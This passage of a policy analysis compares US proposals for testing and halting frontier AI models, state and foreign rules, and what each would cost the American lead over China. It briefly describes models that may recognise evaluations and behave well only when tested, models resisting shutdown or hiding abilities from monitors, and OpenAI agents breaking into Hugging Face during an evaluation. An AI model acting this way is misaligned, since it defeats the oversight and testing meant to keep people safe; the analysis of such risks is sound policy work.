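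The 30 days come before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners, so officials may see it well before the public does. A draft in May allowed 90 days. Some officials had compared the planned system to the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether a medicine can go on sale, but both the draft and the signed order ruled out compulsory licensing or approval, as Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* explains. The Daily Signal's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* links the president's change of mind to calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders.

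A voluntary review gives companies that expect useful advice a reason to share more than the minimum, and it lets officials build their skills before any law depends on them. But the developer with the most to hide can decline to take part. The order's benchmark also measures only cyber capabilities, so a model dangerous only in biology would not meet it.

Rep. Josh Gottheimer said on the day of the order that its voluntary nature "lacks real teeth" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). On 10 November he and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act. The bill would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before release and after substantial changes, along with information about training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would check whether the models could help with cyberattacks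 or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

| Proposal | Is testing compulsory? | Length of review | Can the government block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order of 2 June | No | Up to 30 days | No |
| American AI Security Act | Yes | 30 days, with a possible 30 more | Generally, until the developer follows the NSA's recommendations, but not if the government misses its deadline |
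| Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley–Blumenthal) | Yes | No fixed period | Yes, if the developer does not take part |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, for the largest developers | Continuing | Only through an emergency order |
| Cantwell's framework | Yes | Continuing | Undecided |

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would set up an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy and forbid anyone to deploy an advanced system without meeting its requirements, with a fine of at least $1 million a day. This is weaker than a licence because the developer's main duties are to take part and hand over information. A company that did both could still release a system after an alarming result. Another bill would have created an AI Safety Board with 45 days for its review, but opponents blocked it in September.

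Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, released her framework on 7 October. The federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write safety standards for frontier models, including open ones. Government and private testers would then check models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm that developers followed the standards. Her plan matters more since the election because she is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and could chair it in January. But the plan has no legislative text, and her staff have left enforcement to later negotiations.

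Other senators have similar aims. Mark Warner, who called a moratorium idiocy, proposes a SAFE AI Act that would have NIST lead model testing, according to Crowell & Moring. The act would also ban software designed to bypass AI safety controls. The bill that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating would let the government block models it considered unsafe, although a company could challenge the decision in federal court, Stan reported. Klobuchar wants government experts involved in testing, while Cruz wants a role for "independent judges" of safety.

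Letting developers release a model if the government misses its deadline, as Gottheimer and Lawler's bill does, reasonably protects them from an agency that delays everything. It also makes the review depend on the agency having enough staff. Suppose five developers each submit six new or substantially changed models a year, and each review occupies a team for 30 days. Two teams could finish about 24 of the 30 reviews, so developers would release roughly six models a year without a completed review. The 30-day extension would help the agency clear a short backlog, but it would not make up for a permanent shortage of staff. A developer that expected a bad result would also have a strong incentive to submit when the agency was busiest.

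The Institute for Security and Technology makes the same objection to another proposal, in which a federal evaluator also has a deadline but cannot block a release at all. The Institute sees liability for severe harm as a necessary backstop, with no blanket exemption for companies that pass the evaluation. The two policies would work well together here, because a developer that released a model before the agency had finished would know it might later have to justify that decision in court.

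### Powers to stop a model

The federal government can already stop some releases without a testing law. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). But Congress designed export controls to keep technology from foreigners, so they are an awkward way to deal with a model that is dangerous wherever it is used. Three proposals would create powers designed for such models.

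The FRONTIER Act's emergency order comes closest to a training halt. If the commerce secretary found that a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, he could suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90. He could renew a final order only if he found such a risk again. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. Defying an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

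An emergency order in effect halts one developer at a time, and it differs from the Sanders bills mainly in what happens if officials do nothing. The Moratorium Act keeps everyone stopped until Congress acts, while a company under an emergency order can resume after 90 days unless the secretary gives new reasons. A secretary who thought every frontier model was imminently dangerous could issue the same order to every developer, but would need evidence against each one.

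The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is aimed at models already in use. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in July. Large AI companies would have to maintain the ability to cut off users and shut down their systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it after certain incidents, including a model resisting shutdown, hiding its abilities from a monitoring system, or doing something unintended that killed at least 10 people or cost at least $100 million.

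The shutdown order would take effect while the company appealed. The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the request would fail if officials did not answer within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Unlike an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act, a shutdown order has no expiry date in the bill. Acting quickly could help if an agent were spreading through hospital networks, but if the secretary were wrong, the shutdown could endanger hospitals that depended on the model. The bill would require the department to consider that danger when it writes its rules.

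The Kill Switch Act applies to systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing at cloud prices. If an hour on an H100 chip costs $2, that sum buys about 7 × 10^25 operations at 40% of the chip's peak speed, which is close to the usual threshold of 10^26. The operator must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. If "the technology" means a particular model, the newest and least understood models would be exempt until they had a year of sales. The department could correct this when it updated the definitions.

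Anthropic's draft bill, which it has shared privately with members of Congress, would make stopping a model harder. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for an order, and no other federal agency could suspend a model. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), an order would require a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

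Anthropic has an obvious interest in limiting a power that the government has just used against it, but a judge would still be a useful check on the political abuse of risk estimates. Judges can also act within hours when they must. The greater difficulty is that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge that a disaster was near, using tests that experts interpret differently. The judge would probably be reluctant to stop a very valuable product on that evidence.

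None of the three proposals clearly fits the July attack on Hugging Face. The Kill Switch Act excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking part in an evaluation, though a lawyer could argue that the evaluation ended when they broke into another company. The Act also covers only technology that a company offers to others, and the agents' main model was unreleased. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) lists whether the Act covers such incidents as an open question.

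The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft have a different problem, which is that none of the incidents disclosed by leading laboratories caused $1 billion of damage or widespread deaths, according to Baker Botts. Both proposals cover future risks, so the commerce secretary could argue that the same agents might do much worse next time. He would also have to learn of the risk in time to act. The FRONTIER Act gives a verifier 72 hours to report an imminent risk, but OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents a week after it had ended, when an order could only have prevented another one.

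Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill before it adjourns in January, when he joins the House Democratic leadership. Lau and colleagues report that the Leadership Now Project, a business group, also asks in its November plan for authority to halt the release of catastrophically risky models. This authority has a political advantage over a moratorium, because legislators can vote for it without voting to stop anything today.

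### State laws and the fight over federal limits

States have mostly required disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes the largest developers publish a safety framework and report on each new frontier model when they release it. These developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires similar disclosures and generally gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits. None of these laws makes a developer wait for official approval before releasing a model.

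An auditor checks whether a company followed its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass every audit. A tester checks whether the model is dangerous. The FRONTIER Act tries to cover both. Large developers would need an annual audit. The largest, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also need a verifier to judge whether their precautions were good enough. The Commerce Department would set minimum standards for the frameworks.

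As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding duties on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes an earlier draft by the same two sponsors with a three-year limit on state rules. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place. The revision would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models. She had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

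CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, wants a single set of national AI rules. Its chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Some $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends heavily on his assumptions about adoption. It also covers state AI laws of every kind. The saving for frontier testing alone must be far smaller, because only a handful of companies train such models and they could often give several states the same report.

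Differences in definitions could still cause trouble. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with foreign rules, warns that disputes over definitions and scope have been significant obstacles to legislation even when governments broadly agreed. The FRONTIER Act, for example, lets the Commerce Department raise the 10^26-operation threshold but not lower it. If better methods made a dangerous model possible with 5 × 10^25 operations, Congress would have to change the law to cover it.

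### Europe, Britain and China

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, the same figure at which the Sanders–Casar pause would begin. The provider of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission gained its main enforcement powers only on 2 August 2026.

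The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require a provider to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. But a provider does not need the Commission's permission before release. Europe therefore requires developers to test their models, and the regulator can step in afterwards. This avoids the queue that a small agency would create, but it means a badly tested model can reach customers before the regulator acts. The duties also apply mainly to models placed on the European market, so they do less about a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory.

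Britain's AI Security Institute tests some frontier models before release, but only with the developers' agreement. It has no legal power to demand access or delay a launch. Its experience suggests that a government can build a capable testing team before it has a licensing law. But a company could withdraw its cooperation just when the institute most needed it.

China comes closer to requiring tests before release, though for different dangers. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies that offer the public generative AI services capable of influencing opinion must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. In practice, they must complete the filing before a public launch. An official technical standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample of 1,000 must be acceptable. The questions cover political content,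 discrimination, privacy and similar matters, so a model that is very good at breaking into computers could still pass. The rules also do not cover models that a company uses only internally.

An American law on catastrophic risk would therefore have no close foreign equivalent. Europe's rules come closest in the dangers they cover, while China's come closest in making companies wait before releasing a model.

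### What a test can miss

A successful attack during testing proves that a model is dangerous, but failed attacks are much weaker evidence that it is safe. If testers make n independent attempts to get harmful help, each with probability p of working, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^n. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, so a thousand failures rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above roughly 0.3%. If criminals later made 100,000 similar attempts, as many as 300 could still succeed.

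Even that calculation makes testing look more reliable than it is, because criminals look for new methods and share the ones that work instead of repeating random attempts. Users also find ways to get more out of a model after release, for instance by connecting it to new software. A test result can therefore go out of date even if the model's parameters stay the same, which is the best argument for Cantwell's continuous testing. This is also why several bills require another assessment after a substantial change, though a change in how customers use a model might not qualify.

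Models can also recognise that they are being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested models on 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use. Given one of each at random, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the evaluation as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline. This makes it hard to rule out that models behave better when they notice a test, though it does not show that they do. A model that behaved well only when it noticed a test could pass every stage of the procedure above.

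A model that behaves differently when tested is a bigger problem for assessing loss of control than for assessing misuse. Testers can check whether a model can explain how to make a weapon by training it further and seeing whether the ability appears. But to check whether it would disobey when nobody was watching, they have to convince it that nobody is. Lawmakers have only partly noticed this problem. The Kill Switch Act treats a model that hides its abilities as an emergency, but it excludes structured testing, so a model caught deliberately failing an official test would not count.

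The last weakness is that a review before public release may come months after the developer has started using the model. By then, a spy could have stolen it, and its agents could have attacked someone. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations asked for compulsory, independent evaluation before models are used, whether inside or outside a company. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project also signed the letter, so at least one leading advocate of slowing AI development sees testing as part of the answer.

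### Testing during training and from inside the company

One remedy is to test the model during training. Developers already save copies of the parameters as a run progresses, and testers could examine some of them. If they did so each time the total computation doubled, they would test the 29-day, 10^26-operation run described earlier at about days 4, 7, 15 and 29. Testing every few days would be safer, because half of the training would otherwise take place between the last two tests, when the model was most capable.

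A 30-day government review cannot fit inside a 29-day training run, so tests during training would have to be automated, with a rule for stopping the run if a score rose too high. Early copies also tend to do worse than the finished model because they have not been through the reinforcement learning that makes it useful, so a low score halfway through would be weak reassurance. A high score would be much more useful, since it could stop the run before the developer had a finished model to steal or misuse. A law requiring such tests would make mandatory testing very similar to a training halt, except that evidence about a particular model, and not a compute threshold alone, would trigger the stop.

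Another remedy is to place outside evaluators inside the company permanently. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September to admit such evaluators. Evaluators with employee-level access could see which unreleased models the company was using, read reports of odd behaviour and watch how the safeguards performed in ordinary work. They could also study how a model behaved on real tasks, which would make it harder for the model to get away with behaving well only during evaluations.

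Embedded evaluators would need somewhere to report dangers and protection from the company, which controls their access and may pay them. The FRONTIER Act offers a possible route for such reports. Its verifiers would have access at any time, and an urgent warning from one could lead to a 45-day suspension, even of an unreleased model. Under a purely voluntary arrangement, an evaluator who found the same danger could warn the company and perhaps publish the finding, but the company would still decide whether to stop.

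## How much of a country's lead each policy would cost

Published estimates of the American lead over China range from about three months to nine. A policy that delayed the United States by two months would use up most of a three-month lead but less than a quarter of a nine-month lead. Disagreements about how much of the lead each policy would use up are therefore partly about the size of the lead itself.

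### How far ahead the United States is

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since 2023, Chinese models have taken an average of seven months to match the best American score on this index. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

Epoch AI also compares open-weight models with closed ones, which is close to comparing the two countries because most Chinese developers release their best models with open weights. It finds that open models have been four months behind on average since January, or 8 points on the index. But it also finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take about seven months. The gaps in points and months can diverge for a while because new models arrive in jumps, but the four-month figure is uncertain.

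Both comparisons use model release dates. ChinaTalk points out that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk therefore adds two months to the American lead, which brings Epoch's average to nine months.

Other measures make the gap look tiny. The Next Web (2026) reports Stanford University's finding that the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% in March. The figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was rated 1,503 and a ByteDance model 1,464. On this kind of scale, only the difference between two ratings is meaningful, and 39 points implies that voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. Adding 1,000 points to both ratings would not change that prediction, but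 it would cut the percentage lead from 2.7% to 1.6%. Voters also mostly ask ordinary questions, which many models can now answer well.

Exam scores have a similar flaw. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, cites a popular multiple-choice exam on which the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. Once the leading models get nearly everything right, the gap on the exam has to shrink, regardless of the gap on harder tasks.

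Expectations about the lead have swung widely this year. In July the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Shen's *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026) reported that some analysts thought the model could narrow the gap within weeks. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), which carries a comparison by Bloomberg Businessweek, describes it as nearly equal to Anthropic's best model at the time. Businessweek had seven models build a website for an imaginary coffee business. Most of the sites worked fully, and the job cost $11.91 with Kimi K3 and $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5. The test is good evidence about price but weak evidence about the lead, because a task that most models can complete doesn't show which is the most capable.

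By late November opinion had reversed. The best public American model scored 65 on an index published by the testing company Artificial Analysis, and the best Chinese one scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Part of that gap comes from a change in how Artificial Analysis calculates its scores. Tom's Hardware expects China's lag of three to six months to grow to as many as nine, because Washington has restricted chip rentals and American companies have made distillation harder.

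The lag also differs by skill. In ChinaTalk's view, China is closest in writing software. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), a survey on a market-news site, reports that a joint American and British assessment found Kimi K3 significantly weaker at hacking than the newest American models. A government worried about cyberattacks may therefore have more time than the overall figures suggest, though this inference is based on only one model.

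The AI Futures Project's range of four to eight months covers most of these estimates, and its midpoint of six months is a reasonable figure for calculating how much of a country's lead a policy would use up.

### Chips, smuggling and rented computers

The American lead in compute is much larger, but its size depends on what one counts. Just Security cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis that put the United States' share of the world's high-end AI computing capacity at 74% and China's at 14%.

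| What is counted | American advantage | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Number of AI chips, end of 2025 (projected) | 3 to 1 | CSIS |
| High-end AI computing capacity, 2025 | 5 to 1 | Just Security |
| Compute available to leading developers, including rented compute | 16 to 1 | ChinaTalk |
| Computing power of newly made chips | 50 to 1 | 80,000 Hours |

Counting chips gives a slow chip the same weight as a fast one, so it understates the American advantage. The 16-to-1 figure is the most useful for assessing a race between developers, because a chip that runs a bank's software does not contribute to frontier training. The ratio for new chips indicates how the totals would change if China had to rely on its own factories. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank CNAS, likewise describes China's shortage of compute as large and growing.

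China does not have to rely on its own factories, however. In early November, 80,000 Hours expected American chips to supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power by the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy these chips legally, smuggle them or rent them.

Legal sales have brought fewer advanced chips into China than the number approved would suggest. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Together they would have filled almost nine data centres of 100,000 chips each. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipments of the H200, the most advanced chip it had permission to sell to China. Beijing had also told Chinese companies to hold off on buying, to protect the country's own chipmakers. Chinese companies instead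 bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards this year, which are made for gaming and design and fall just under the legal limits.

Enforcement seems to work against smuggling when governments try it. After Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the country began to require export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. On 23 November the Commerce Department added seven companies from the region to its list of firms that need a licence to buy American technology, including Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China.

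Renting was the largest source, and until recently it was mostly legal. ByteDance used a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway, and Tencent rented from the American company Oracle. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia carrying suitcases of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule against such rentals. Tom's Hardware reports that data centres in the region now have spare capacity and that Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, has allegedly delayed its releases.

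Chinese factories cannot quickly make up the loss. They lack the most advanced chipmaking machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds, and the fast memory that AI chips need. Only about 16% of the AI chips that Huawei produced this year used Chinese-made memory. DeepSeek adapted its V4 model to run on Huawei chips, but American officials say it trained the model on smuggled Nvidia ones, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Running a finished model on domestic chips is an achievement, but it would not enable China to train new models under an American embargo.

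Export controls on chips probably affect the US lead over China more than any safety rule does. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), Scott Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, of the compute each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China if nobody smuggled chips, about 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate, and less than twice as much if the US government allowed large sales to China. A government that imposed a pause and tightened these controls could lose less of its lead than one that did neither.

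### What Chinese developers get from American ones

If American developers stopped, Chinese progress would depend on what Chinese developers can do without someone to follow. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) therefore separate homegrown ability, which comes from domestic chips, talent and data, from ability derived from the United States. Chinese developers gain the second kind through means including distillation, smuggled chips, purchased training tasks and espionage.

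Distillation helps so much because a model trained with reinforcement learning or related methods may try a hard problem many times before it finds a solution. A rival that records the solution can train its own model on it and skip the failed attempts. American developers now use more than half of their compute for these methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own strongest model, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

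Chinese companies also copy on a large scale. Anthropic reported in September that five of them had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Alibaba accounted for about 151 million.

The Institute for Progress estimates that a 16-fold advantage in compute should put American developers about 13 months ahead, based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past. The actual lead is about half that, and the Institute estimates that distillation explains the difference. ChinaTalk suspects that copying of all kinds narrows the lead by somewhat more. Saif Khan, a researcher in Washington, also thinks the gap could almost double without distillation.

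These estimates are weaker than their agreement suggests. ChinaTalk and 80,000 Hours both rely on the Institute's figure, so the three amount to one estimate. The Institute checked its figure against a few experiments, including DeepSeek's, but a shortfall of six months could also appear if Chinese engineers used their chips better. mtslive's *America First* argues that an American slowdown might slow China too, but by its own account its evidence is mostly a few interesting tweets. There is not yet a measure of what share of each foreign model's ability comes from American models, and *America First* calls for one.

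There is also good evidence that Chinese teams invent techniques independently. American developers have adopted several of them, and DeepSeek became famous for getting more out of fewer chips. More than half of the world's leading AI researchers, counted by papers at a major conference, are of Chinese origin, although many of them work in the United States.

But a developer can be inventive without being able to lead. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways for a developer with few chips to keep up: finding better methods faster than richer rivals, copying those rivals' methods, and training on their models' outputs. Only the first would still work for long if the richer rivals stopped. Epoch's Anson Ho sees little reason to expect poorer developers to be better at finding new methods, since experiments need chips.

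American companies are now trying to stop the copying themselves. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data harvested from its models by 90 to 99%. But the defences may cost it 5 to 7% of its revenue, and it expects attackers to find ways round them. OpenAI says that its testers' success rate at recovering a model's hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. Hiding the reasoning does little to protect programming skills, because a customer can see every file the model edits and every test it runs. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign addresses, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data.

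Methods are even harder to protect than outputs. Researchers publish papers, change employers and discuss their work at parties. In 2023 a breach at OpenAI exposed internal details of its AI development.

### What a training halt would cost

The time until a rival catches up with a country that has stopped training is simple to calculate:

months to catch up = lead in months ÷ rival's pace

The pace is the rival's speed during the halt divided by the frontier's speed before it. A six-month lead over China lasts six months if China advances at the frontier's earlier speed, 12 months at half that speed and 18 months at a third. If the leader needs three months to train a new model after the halt, it has to restart after 3, 9 or 15 months, respectively, to stay ahead.

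A short halt would use up only part of the lead. A six-month halt would shorten the lead by six months if China kept advancing at the pre-halt pace, by three months at half that pace, and by two months at a third of it. This calculation assumes that American developers make no progress during the halt. In practice, their engineers would keep thinking, and a halt that allowed small experiments would shorten the lead by less.

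The AI Futures Project estimates that the present lead is four to eight months and that China would take about a year to catch up. These estimates imply that Chinese developers would move at between a third and two-thirds of the old pace.

The Institute for Progress's figures give a similar answer by a different method. If China's homegrown ability is 13 months behind and keeps improving at the frontier's pace before the halt, it will reach the halted frontier in 13 months. Chinese developers could get there sooner by continuing to distil the American models already on sale, or later if their homegrown progress also depends on American methods. Copying helps a follower only until it reaches the frontier, so on these assumptions China's slow average progress during that year would be a poor guide to its speed afterwards. It might then move ahead at the full pace from before the halt, and if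 the halt lasted six months after China caught up, the United States could end up six months behind.

Limits short of a complete halt would reduce a country's lead by less than their size suggests, because each step forward in capability takes several times as much compute as the one before. If a 16-fold advantage equals 13 months, then a twofold one equals about three, since 16-fold is four doublings. A developer that had to halve the compute it used for improving its models would fall about three months behind its old schedule. One that now uses half of its chips for this and had to cut that share to 5%, as in the AI Futures Project's strictest allocation, would fall about 11 months behind. That is more than the present lead, although Chinese developers would also slow down as they ran out of new American models to copy.

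### What a construction freeze would cost

Under a construction freeze, American compute would stay roughly flat while China's kept growing. If China's grows by a constant factor every year, the time until the two are equal is:

years to equality = log(American advantage) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

| American advantage at the start | China grows 1.5 times a year | 2 times a year | 2.5 times a year |
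|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 1 | 4.0 years | 2.3 years | 1.8 years |
| 10 to 1 | 5.7 years | 3.3 years | 2.5 years |
| 16 to 1 | 6.8 years | 4.0 years | 3.0 years |

The right-hand column is close to the growth that a Chinese ministry reported over the past year. Judging by spending, growth may be somewhat slower. Heffernan puts capital spending at China's largest internet companies at about $102 billion in 2026, up more than 80%, compared with $764 billion at five American ones. Compute does not grow in proportion to spending, because chips improve and because buyers under an embargo pay extra for them or do without.

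Chinese companies may also run short of money. Kyle Chan said in testimony to the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party that Chinese start-ups are short of capital as well as chips. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. If the November rule holds and Chinese factories stay short of memory, growth of 1.5 times a year seems more likely than 2.5, and the freeze would take much longer to erase the American advantage.

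The United States would lose ground long before China matched its total computing power. If China's computing power grew 2.5-fold a year during the freeze, it would close a 16-fold gap in about three years. The whole gap is worth 13 months of progress, so each year of the freeze would remove a little over four months of that advantage. If copying continues to cancel half of the advantage from compute, the actual lead would shrink by about two months a year. Alexander values compute more highly, at one to two years for a tenfold advantage, which implies a yearly loss of five to ten months before copying is counted.

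Even so, freezing construction for a year would probably use up less of a country's lead than halting training for a year. At half the old pace, a year-long training halt would use up six months of lead, which is the entire US lead. The freeze would also do less to slow the frontier.

The lead could hold up better than these figures suggest if American companies moved chips from serving customers to training, though they would give up revenue to do so. It could also shrink faster, because many companies would want the same chips and the most advanced developers might not get them.

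### What testing and liability would cost

Safety rules like those of California and New York would reduce a country's lead far less than either halt. Two nonprofits that test frontier models, METR and Apollo Research, have budgets of about $5 million and $15 million a year, so Alexander allows $25 million for a company to do the same work. That is at most 0.1% of the cost of a training run, which he puts at $25 billion or more. People at AI companies told him the true figure was about ten times higher, or 1%, counting staff time, complexity and delay. He adds another 1% for rules that safety advocates might ask for next, such as outside audits.

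A cost can be converted into time if training compute keeps growing at a steady rate. With fivefold growth a year:

days lost = 365 × ln(1 + extra cost) ÷ ln 5

An extra cost of 2% would shorten a country's lead by about 4.5 days. Alexander similarly notes that, with this extra cost, an American model that would have been ten times the size of China's best would still be about 9.8 times its size.

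His estimate is rough, and it covers the mild laws on disclosure and testing that legislators were discussing when he wrote. He also considers what would happen if he were wrong by a factor of ten and there were ten such rules. By the same formula, a single rule that added 10% to the cost of training would set American developers back three weeks. Ten of them would multiply that cost by 2.6 and set developers back about seven months, roughly the whole lead. No proposal now before Congress looks that expensive, but legislators tend to add rules more often than they remove them.

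The formula also omits release delays. A 30- or 60-day review before release makes customers wait longer for a model, but the developer can spend that time training the next one, so the country's lead in capability need not shrink. Epoch's measure would still show a smaller lead because it uses release dates, and critics could cite a decline that was partly caused by the review itself. According to ChinaTalk, release delays might even widen the true gap, because Chinese developers would have to wait longer for new models to distil.

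Waiting for approval sets a company back more when it cannot use the model either. If testers had to approve a model before its developer used it internally, a 60-day review would also delay any help the model gave with building its successor. A rule that required approval before training would set the company back further, because every day of waiting would delay progress by a day. Abiri counts it as a success that the American drug regulator's median review time fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress introduced fees and deadlines. A ten-month wait for permission to train would still be longer than the entire American lead.

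Delayed releases also cost money, and some customers can switch to Chinese models. El Financiero describes Polsia, a San Francisco start-up that cut its AI bill from $1 million a month to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a Chinese model. Its founder would still prefer Anthropic's models if price didn't matter. Companies like his might switch sooner if the best American models were released late, although cheaper American models compete for the same customers.

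There is little direct evidence for liability, because the first lawsuits over rogue agents are still under way. If a developer had to take the $9.9 billion in punitive damages from the earlier example out of a $25 billion training budget, it would lose nearly four months by the same formula, or about one month with a $75 billion budget. Only the company that caused the accident would pay, so the country's lead would shrink by less than this, and perhaps not at all if a second American developer was close behind. Smaller costs such as insurance would affect every developer, at about three weeks for every 10% they added to the price of training.

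Companies that oppose regulation expect it to reduce the lead by more. Abiri quotes OpenAI's warning that even modest compliance requirements could "undermine our national security". Abiri thinks this is mostly wrong, and notes that firms in a British programme for testing new financial products raised more money than their competitors. That comparison is weak evidence, because the regulator chose which firms to admit and may have chosen the better ones. Abiri is more convincing on China, which also slows its own companies. Baidu had to hold back a chatbot for about six months in 2023 while officials completed a security assessment. When rules slow both countries, the lead changes only by the difference between the two delays.

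Badly designed rules can be expensive. Abiri cites research finding that the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law of 2010, raised the industry's costs by more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest. The same burden on frontier AI would equal the price of an entire training run every year. Alexander worries more about laws such as Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which would have made schools, hospitals and businesses assess their use of AI for discrimination every year. Such rules hardly slow model training but could slow adoption, where he thinks China has its best chance.

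Some safety rules might lengthen the lead. California's SB 53 makes large developers describe how they protect unreleased models from theft. Alexander also hopes for devices that report where chips are, which would help governments enforce a future pause and catch smugglers in the meantime. If better security stopped China from obtaining one stolen model, it would preserve months of the lead, far more than the 4.5 days by which the rules shorten it.

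### What a lead is worth

Abiri calls giving up safety rules for speed the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that it makes sense only if a lead lasts, rules slow developers down, and developing the technology first makes a country safer, and he rejects all three assumptions. He thinks rivals copy any advance within months, so a country that drops its safeguards takes on lasting risks for a temporary benefit. Anthropic, by contrast, argues that tighter export controls and an end to distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

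The record since 2023 fits neither view very well. Abiri expected leads to disappear quickly, and his figures end in February 2025, when the Arena gap had fallen to 1.7%. But Epoch's average lead is still about seven months, and the United States has developed every frontier model since 2023. The lead also hasn't grown as large as Anthropic hopes, despite an enormous US advantage in chips.

A permanent seven-month lead can be very useful or nearly useless, depending on its purpose. It can give American software companies half a year to repair the flaws that a hacking model as good as Anthropic's Mythos would find, but it cannot stop China from getting such a model, which 80,000 Hours expects to happen within months. Losing two months of the lead should therefore matter a great deal to someone who wants time to prepare, while someone who hopes to keep a capability from China permanently will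 be disappointed whether or not Congress passes a halt.

A month of lead would be worth more if AI began to do most AI research. If that tripled the speed of progress, a six-month lead would be worth as much as an 18-month lead is now. Alexander thinks such a lead could decide the contest if American models became superintelligent while China's were still approaching that point. This is the best reason to protect the lead, and people who fear losing control of such systems can accept it too. The AI Futures Project considers extra time most valuable late in the approach to superintelligence, when the danger is greatest and the models are good enough to help with safety research. It criticises fixed limits on compute because they gain most of their time early. On that view, a halt today uses up lead that would be more useful later, unless the halt also slows China or improves security.

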